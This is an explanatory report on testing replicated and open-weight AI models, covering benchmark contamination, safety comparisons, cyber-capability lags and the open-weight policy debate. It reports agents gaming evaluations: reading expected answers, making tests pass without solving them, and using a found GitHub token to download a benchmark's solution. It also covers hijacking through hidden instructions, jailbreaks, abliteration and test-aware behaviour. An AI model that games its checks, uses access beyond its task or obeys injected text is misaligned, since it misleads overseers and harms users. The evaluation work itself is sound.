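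Test questions can also end up in the training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. SWE-Bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, uses real problems from public software projects, so many of the solutions are on the web. CAISI keeps PortBench private. The table gives CAISI's results on both benchmarks, including those from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model.

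| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The five models are within eight points of each other on the public test and 37 points apart on the private one. This difference is a good reason to distrust a tie on the public test, but it doesn't prove that the Chinese models had seen the answers. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed American model, has almost the same pair of scores. PortBench may be harder in a way that separates strong models from weaker ones.

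A favourable harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes its replies to the test, can raise a score too. When CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without a prompt recommended by the developer, the scores were 5–10% lower. In *K2-Horizon*, the flagship solved 46.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, after reinforcement learning. The K2 Team then fine-tuned it on data that included sessions in the same harness, and the score rose to 70.2%. The harness also rejected fewer replies for bad formatting, down from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11. Some of the 24-point gain therefore probably comes from training in this harness and may not carry over to another.

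A tester also has to know which version of the weights is running, because many people use compressed ones. The smallest standard download of the K2 Team's 3.7B model stores most weights in about four bits instead of 16, and it averages 66.3% over seven benchmarks, against 73.2% for the full version. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format because the developer appears to serve that format to its users. CAISI first reproduced two of the developer's published scores, which is a simple way to catch mistakes in the test set-up.

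### What thirty questions can show

Many mathematics benchmarks have only about 30 questions. Suppose that the original answers 18 of 30 correctly (60%) and the copy 15 (50%). If the questions are a random sample of the ones that could have been asked, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{30}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}} \approx 0.128,$$

or about 13 points. The 95% interval is roughly twice that in each direction, so the true gap could be anywhere from 35 points in the original's favour to 15 in the copy's. Two equally good models that each solve 55% of such questions would differ by three or more about half the time.

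A tie would be no more informative, because the original could still be 25 points better even if both models had scored 50%. Reducing the margin of error to ten points takes about 190 questions.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because a hard question is usually hard for both, but in this example it isn't enough to rule out chance. In the clearest case, the original would solve everything the copy solved and three more. If chance alone decided which model solved each of those three, one model or the other would get all three a quarter of the time.

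### A claim that outsiders could not reproduce

Reflection 70B is the best-known open model to have failed an independent check. Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced this fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama in September 2024 and called it the best open model in the world. Outsiders who downloaded the weights got much lower scores than he had published. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a hosted version, which did better. The testers couldn't see which model was answering, and some users suspected that the service was passing requests to Claude. A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied training data, published a review in which he attributed some of the inflated scores to an error in the test code.

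A test of a hosted service is therefore weak evidence about the weights. CAISI downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own servers, though it warns that the developer's service may give different results. A replicator can make this kind of check possible by publishing the weights, the test code and the model's full answers.

### Equal on tool use, behind on expert science

The K2 flagship has caught up unevenly, as its scores beside those of three closed models show:

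| Test | K2-Horizon | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (tool use) | 65.3 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| MCPMark (tool use) | 67.7 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 23.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 40.1 |

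Toolathlon-Verified has 108 tasks, so each score has a standard error of up to about 4.6 points. The flagship's lead over Terra and its deficit to Luna are both well within that, so it is fair to call the flagship "equal" to each of them. But on CritPt, the closed models score about two to three times as high as the flagship.

The gap also appears on a new test that the K2 Team built from 200 mathematics preprints whose authors later corrected them. The flagship found 35.7% of 717 known flaws, Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8%, and GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%. Astra had an advantage because the scoring doesn't penalise false alarms and Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, while the other models reported two to seven.

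Similarly, the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 gained more in mathematics than in science knowledge. Developers can teach tool use in simulated workplaces after pre-training, but facts and expert judgement probably depend more on the model's size and pre-training data. A replicator who tests only the skills that post-training targeted will overestimate the copy.

### Cheating during the test

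AI agents can also raise their scores by cheating during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old test records for two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives the answer away, such as a published walkthrough or a newer version of the software it has to repair. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks that its code would fail. Cheating produced successful solutions in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of the records on two public benchmarks. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, the share was at least 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server instead of using the flaw.

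The K2 Team audited its flagship in a similar way. It had made 712 attempts at the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 500 had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each of those 500 and flagged 24 as cheating, all on just ten tasks:

| What the agent did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's set-up files | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the public project behind the task | 5 |
| Used correct results visible in files that came with the task | 5 |
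| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Made the tests pass without solving the task | 2 |

Counting these as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. Comparing the lower score with rivals' published scores would be unfair, because the team did not audit those.

In one flagged attempt, the agent had to recover data from a damaged database and accidentally deleted the file it needed. It then noticed a GitHub access token on the machine, found the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded an encrypted copy of the file. It decrypted the copy and completed the recovery.

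### Why behaviour doesn't come with ability

A pre-trained model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to refuse during post-training and rarely publish the data they use, so an outsider can reproduce the architecture and pre-training almost perfectly and still have to devise their own safety training.

Some of a closed model's behaviour also comes from filters that the provider runs outside the network. When CAISI tested the safeguards of American closed models, it left these filters on, as they are for the public. It tested GLM-5.2 without filters, as someone running the downloaded weights would use it. This is a fair comparison of the systems people use, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the networks. Michaelov and colleagues add that some closed systems adapt to a user's past conversations, so the tester's account history can also affect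 the result.

Further training can undo safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and it stopped refusing most harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. Anyone who has the weights can also use abliteration, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it. CAISI did not test models altered in this way, so its results on open-weight models measure only how easily someone can misuse them through prompts.

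Even a team that builds on its own earlier work can't assume that the new model will behave like the old one. The K2 Team compared its flagship model with the previous one, K2-V2, on 16,458 prompts from 88 safety tests. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.967 | 0.918 |
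| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.637 | 0.800 |

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. More of these attacks succeed against the newer model, but it refuses far fewer innocent users. Neither change is visible in the averages, which are identical. Someone checking a copy against its original should therefore compare the results one domain at a time.

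### What government testers found

The models in government tests are attempts to catch up with the frontier rather than copies of a particular original, so the tests compare their behaviour with that of leading American models in general.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One part tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

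CAISI is independent of the developers but belongs to a government with a stake in the outcome. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying the report shows "American AI dominates". Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but it would still help if other groups repeated the tests, some of which are private.

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It also used an automated attacker that kept adapting to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist this attacker longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones, though CAISI tested this on only one simulated task. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

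The wording of a request strongly affected whether GLM-5.2 refused it. The model refused none of ten tasks that asked for a working exploit of a software flaw without an openly malicious purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI found the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

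The joint assessment also illustrates how ability and conduct can differ separately from those of the leading models. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored 32% on the exploit benchmark, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 about 21% on that benchmark, so small differences between reports mean little.

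A model's behaviour can also depend on the language it is questioned in. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% for its English answers. An evaluation in English alone would have missed most of this agreement.

### K2-Horizon's conduct as an agent

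The K2 Team tested its own flagship and three other open-weight models on 311 tasks, 254 malicious and 57 harmless, in sandboxes with a browser, files and other tools. The malicious tasks included direct requests, instructions hidden in web pages or files, and conversations that became harmful step by step. For most of the malicious tasks, a judge model read the full record and rated how much usable help the agent had given towards the harmful goal. The first three rows give the percentage of tasks in which the agent gave little or no such help.

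| | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct malicious requests | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| Hidden instructions | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| All malicious tasks | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

GLM-5.2's 13-point lead over K2-Horizon on the malicious tasks is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but Kimi K3's seven-point lead could be chance. Each model attempted each task only once, and the judge was GPT-4o, a much older model than those tested. The team included no closed models, so the results don't show whether K2-Horizon behaves worse than the models it was built to match.

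K2-Horizon refused explicitly worded harmful requests more often than it refused to take harmful actions. It fully refused 84.3% of direct requests in the most explicitly worded category. It refused only 30.0% of malicious file operations, compared with 85.0% for GLM-5.2. For requests to run malicious code, its refusal rate was 23.1%, and all four models did about equally badly. The K2 Team calls this pattern shallow safety, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that description. Anyone checking a copy should therefore test it with tools as well as in conversation.

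The team had used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate most of the final fine-tuning data, but K2-Horizon's behaviour differed from theirs. In conversation, it refused direct requests for harmful content more reliably than either. As an agent, it fully refused only one of the 40 tasks with hidden instructions, compared with six for each of the teacher models. With so few tasks, this difference may be due to chance, and nobody has trained the model without the teachers' data to see what that data changed.

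A weak copy can look safer than it is because it fails at harmful tasks. The K2 Team's 32B model gave little or no harmful help in 59.1% of the malicious tasks, about the same as the flagship, but completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones. Some of its apparent restraint probably comes from lack of skill and could disappear if someone improved the model. Reports should therefore give an agent's safety score alongside its score on harmless tasks.

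The team advises against letting any of its models work unattended or with broad authority. It also warns that its scores are probably optimistic, because no attacker adapted to the models' defences.

### Early signs of behavioural divergence

Four signs can show that a copy's behaviour is diverging from the original's before anyone is harmed. Researchers have not measured all of them in open models.

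| Sign | Open models from other developers | The original companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting tests | 24 of K2-Horizon's 500 passes | GPT-5 and o3 found solutions online |
| Acting outside the assigned task | Hijacking tests of DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2 and K2-Horizon | Hijacking tests, and incidents that the companies disclosed |
| Different conduct when the model suspects a test | Not tested by CAISI or the K2 Team | Anthropic has reported it for Claude |
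| Refusal rates that shift between checkpoints | Measured between K2-V2 and K2-Horizon, not within a run | Mostly published for finished models |

To check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, an evaluator can give it the same task in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. This check matters for all the agent results above, because a capable model might recognise that a simulated office with invented data is a test.

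Shifts between checkpoints are easier to study. The K2 Team released 68 checkpoints of its flagship model, and anyone with enough chips could run the same harmful requests on each. With 200 requests and a refusal rate of about 90%, a change of six points between two checkpoints would be hard to explain by chance. The team has already tracked another behaviour across checkpoints. Late in mid-training, the agent got stuck sending repeated interrupt commands in 12.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench. After reinforcement learning, it solved more tasks but still got stuck in 11.6% of attempts. Only the final fine-tuning brought the share below 1%.

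A model that behaves differently from a closed one is not always worse. On 40 cybersecurity tasks, CAISI found that GPT-5 used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3 in one, while DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ never did. The newer closed models may have been better at searching. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models had acted outside their limits. A perfect copy of such a model would repeat its faults, so evaluators should also measure the copy and the original against a written standard of acceptable conduct.

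K2-Horizon did better than closed models on one measure of honesty. On AA-Omniscience, it recalled far fewer facts than they did but scored 74.7 for avoiding false answers, compared with 60.6 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7.4 and 10.2 for the two GPT-5.6 models.

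## Whether the spread of replicas is a safety problem

A badly behaved copy is more dangerous if many people can run it. The wider worry is proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to more people and organisations through released weights, theft, distillation or independent work. Strict replication currently contributes little to proliferation. The models that concern governments most come from developers who caught up with the frontier using their own designs and then released the weights publicly. Most of the evidence is about cyberattack abilities, which testers can measure safely in simulated networks.

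### The case for restricting the spread

The central argument is that a release cannot be undone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, says that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users, repair safeguards as weaknesses appear or withdraw the model. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the outcome "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also lists benefits of openness and does not ask for a ban.

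After a release, the only safeguards that every copy keeps are those inside the weights, and these are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, but an outside test also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. The security company Irregular gave the model thirteen attack scenarios and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

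The number of holders matters too. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of causing a serious accident or attack in a year, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With p at 1%, that is about 5% for five holders and 63% for a hundred. The values are invented, and the formula assumes that extra holders do nothing to protect anyone, which supporters of open models dispute. The same arithmetic applies to the decision to release, since one willing developer is enough to make an ability public.

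Most supporters of restriction favour structured access over locking models away entirely. Under structured access, people use a model through a service that its developer controls, and only vetted users get the most dangerous functions. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for the models best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

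### The case for keeping models open

Supporters of open models ask how much more harm a release would let people do than they already could with a search engine, ordinary hacking tools, closed models and older open ones. Researchers call this difference the marginal risk. A model that explains a well-known attack may look alarming in a test but add almost no risk in practice.

This is the right comparison for a single release, but it can mislead over a series. Once one strong model is public, releasing another equally strong one adds almost no further risk. Ten releases, each slightly better than the last, could all pass this test and still greatly increase what publicly available models can do.

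Openness also helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (Z.ai), to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls that claim overstated. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" but said the model's abilities can also help defenders find weaknesses earlier and fix them faster, according to a statement quoted by traeai.

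A defender might prefer open weights for practical reasons. AISI points out that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes a less technical argument, about power. It holds that government restrictions are the greater risk, since they would favour one kind of company and could let officials interfere with access to information. The think tank, which generally favours limited government, also says concerns about cybersecurity should apply to all models, open or closed. That is fair for what a model can do, but the provider of a closed model can still switch it off after something goes wrong.

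### Using the delay to prepare

Some people expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do, and want to use the time before that happens. Open-model developer Nathan Lambert called GLM-5.3 another step towards "the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities across the economy", according to traeai.

Anthropic took this approach in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic describes the model as the first able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had appeared elsewhere.

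The 10,000 vulnerabilities are good evidence that the defenders used their head start, but weaker evidence that systems are now protected, because attackers can exploit a flaw until someone writes a fix and users install it. The organisations slowest to install fixes benefit least from a head start, and the hospitals in Papadatos's example may be among them.

### How long the delay is for cyberattack

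AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from exercises for beginners to problems for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

The institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, was later used to test Kimi K3. It requires a 32-step attack involving about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as a model almost seven months older.

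| Test | Open model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Equal to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
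| Epoch AI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | Equal to the best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

The institute summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both estimates are similar to or somewhat longer than Epoch AI's four-month lag for general ability.

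The main caveat is that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever recorded. The lag was measured on earlier progress, so it can't be used to predict how long open developers will need to make the same jump. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI did little to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

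Later results on the jump are mixed. Anthropic's researchers describe GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, as strong at building complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 finished three of the thirteen scenarios at least once each, the best result the company has recorded for an open-weight model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a few weeks before GLM-5.3 and did much worse on the hardest exploits. The joint UK and US assessment's exploit benchmark uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs inside Chrome. The leading American models gained full control of the target on 20 of them and Kimi K3 on none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how hard the task is.

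The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a much smaller gap in another test, run on two simulated corporate networks built by the testing company Vals. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, while Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. The models were following instructions with many steps, which may have spared them some of the planning needed in the UK institute's ranges. The testers there couldn't tell whether models got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning.

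Closed models have meanwhile advanced. On 1 December 2026, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for the newer Astra model.

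The institute attached many caveats to this result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, one important Windows protection was disabled, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. If the lag of four to seven months applies here, which nobody has yet shown, an open model could repeat the result in the first half of 2027.

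### Who can run a released model

Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes. Spread over 2.8 trillion parameters, that is roughly four and a half bits each, so the file is already heavily compressed. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, which means that

$$\frac{1{,}560}{141} \approx 11.1,$$

or 12 chips, are needed just to hold the weights. More memory goes to the text that the model is working on. A single server with eight chips is too small, and two servers would cost $32 an hour at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

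This rules out home computers but would do little to stop a criminal group with some money. GLM-5.3, the best open model for cyberattack, is much easier to run than the largest open model. It has 320 billion parameters, so even at an uncompressed 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 640 gigabytes and fit on one eight-chip server.

Many users don't need their own hardware, because hosting companies run open models and charge by the token. A 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates that an attempt of the same size would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' listed prices. A host can monitor and refuse customers much as a closed provider can, but customers can move to another host or run the model themselves.

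Low prices also make unreliable models more useful to an attacker. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts is

$$1-0.9^{22} \approx 90\%.$$

One success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the success rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. Attempts against a real company are also not independent, because a failed attempt may alert the people defending the network.

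### How much access adds to harm

An AI model's high score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not necessarily mean that a beginner can use that knowledge. In the best available experiment on this, a randomised trial published in 2026, novices working in a biology laboratory with help from AI models did not do significantly better on the main measure than those without it.

Written tests from around the same time suggested a much greater danger. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models beat the institute's baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. The contrast suggests that laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement that written answers don't supply. Supporters of open models can reasonably cite the trial as evidence that marginal risk is lower than written tests imply.

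The trial can't settle the matter, though. It used models from mid-2025, and no similar experiment with 2026 models appears to exist. Its null result means only that any benefit was too small to detect with that number of people. It also tested only novices, and a trained biologist might get more or less out of the same model.

There is plenty of evidence about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but much less about actual harm. The government institutes and Irregular worked in simulated networks, so their results concern what an attacker could do. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but closed models carried it out during a test by their own developer. It supports the worry about accidents but doesn't show that open weights make them more likely.

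A lack of recorded misuse is weak evidence that open models are safe. A closed provider can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps central logs for copies running on private servers. Fewer cases would therefore become known even if open models caused as much harm as closed ones.

### Whether older models can find the same flaws

Restricting a new model achieves little if older ones can do the same work. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, some security researchers claimed that smaller and older models could find the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Critics replied that those models had been shown the right piece of code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence on what Mythos could do.

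Simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (separate pieces of code), ten of which contain a serious flaw. An older model flags 80% of the flawed functions but also 5% of the sound ones. If it sees only the ten flawed functions, it finds eight and looks excellent. If it searches the whole program, it reports the same eight along with about 500 false alarms, and somebody has to check them all. A better model that finds the same eight but flags only 0.1% of sound functions would score no higher on the first test, but would raise only about ten false alarms when searching the whole program.

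A model can also look better at finding vulnerabilities than it is because it remembers code from training. Irregular hid vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, remembered code had contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as confirmation of what the model had already found. Remembering the original code helps a model find a vulnerability that a tester has added, but not one that was there from the start. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

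There is at least one strong example of an older model helping to find serious flaws. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the web, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Researchers at the security firm Calif had found them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, found them separately, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model by then. But Calif's researchers are experts, and the same model failed every attempt on Zero Energy.

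Skilled people can therefore use older models to find some very serious flaws. The evidence for keeping a new model restricted is stronger where the model can work alone, or can turn a flaw into full control of a machine, which Kimi K3 failed to do with the 20 Chrome flaws.

### What each policy can slow down

Proposals to limit proliferation act on different barriers:

| Policy | Barrier it raises | Evidence of an effect |
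|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Computing power for training | Disputed, with reports of evasion |
| Withheld publication | Knowledge of the design, the recipe or a discovery | Makes copying harder, but rivals still catch up |
| Weight security | Theft of a finished model | No public measurements |
| Staged release | Time before attackers have access | More than 10,000 flaws found during Project Glasswing |
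| Limits on distillation | Skills learned from a stronger model's answers | Anonymous reports of delays, and a possible gap in cyber skills |

Chip controls work best before a model is trained, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, while running one takes only a dozen or so. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints.

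Enforcement is a weakness of export controls. The White House alleges that Moonshot had access to NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which are restricted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major NVIDIA customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, the strength of recent Chinese models doesn't show that well-enforced controls would fail.

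Weight security blocks the cheapest route to a replica, since a thief gets the finished model without paying for data, staff or training. A file the size of Kimi K3's takes three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same copy would take two weeks, and somebody might notice. Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies protect their weights, because a successful theft may stay secret.

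Even some open developers now accept staged release. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks is enough to measure the danger but leaves little time to repair software. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep their registration requirements permanently. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by publicly warning about open-weight models with near state-of-the-art cyber skills.

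Anthropic's filters on advanced hacking requests may have unintentionally limited Kimi K3's cyber skills. The Decoder suggests this is why K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, those answers would have included very little about attacks. This explanation fits the scores, but the allegation is disputed, and Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking. GLM-5.3's results a few weeks later suggest that any such protection doesn't last long.

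### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

In late November and early December, AI companies had to decide whether to publish discoveries that could be dangerous. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on results its unreleased Claude models had found in lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems thought to be too hard even for quantum computers. The main result is a method that could, in theory, solve some of the problems behind two new encryption standards faster on a quantum computer, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Outside cryptographers reviewed the findings before publication, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*.

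Two days later the US National Security Agency warned that other, unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems in use. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, then urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces their joint statement.

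The severity of the threat is unclear. The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*, a Reuters story, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic found the flaws and that RSA, one of the most widely used algorithms, is unaffected. The US government said in a second statement that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The companies have not published the discoveries, so independent experts can't check either statement.

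Secrecy gives defenders time only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Nobody would have known to hurry without the warning, but it may also speed up that discovery because rivals now know there is something to find, much as the publicity about GPT-3 sped up its followers.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also reportedly told staff to stop putting cryptography questions to the company's models, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Free Press Journal notes the risk that an outsider will find a weakness first and perhaps publish it. An outsider with a downloaded model would not be bound by the companies' rules or by any arrangement with the NSA.

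If open models could make such discoveries after four to seven months, there would probably be too little time to replace encryption everywhere it protects payments, passports and electronic signatures. But that lag was measured in tests of hacking, not mathematical research, and nobody has reported trying to repeat these discoveries with an open model.

### Washington's debate on open weights

American companies already depend on the models that some officials want to restrict. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens that US customers requested through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a congressional report published in November. The report also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Its recommendations include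 tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American open-weight models.

Uren finds the report vague about the security risks of Chinese models. He sees a greater danger in American developers losing the market to models that are good enough and far cheaper. This economic and strategic argument for more open models conflicts with the safety argument for fewer.

Some proposals try to satisfy both sides. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls on the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that the world will otherwise build on Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models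 (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

A safer American model would help users who want one, but it would not stop an attacker from choosing GLM-5.3. The safer model would also need safeguards that survive further training, and AISI says no current approach guarantees safety.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out. American law could stop companies in the United States from releasing or hosting such models, but it could not recall copies that people have already downloaded. Chinese developers could also keep publishing new models unless their own government stopped them.

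The government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures aimed at closed models. Its framework for reviewing the cyber risk of frontier models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September relies largely on the companies' own controls and on auditors.

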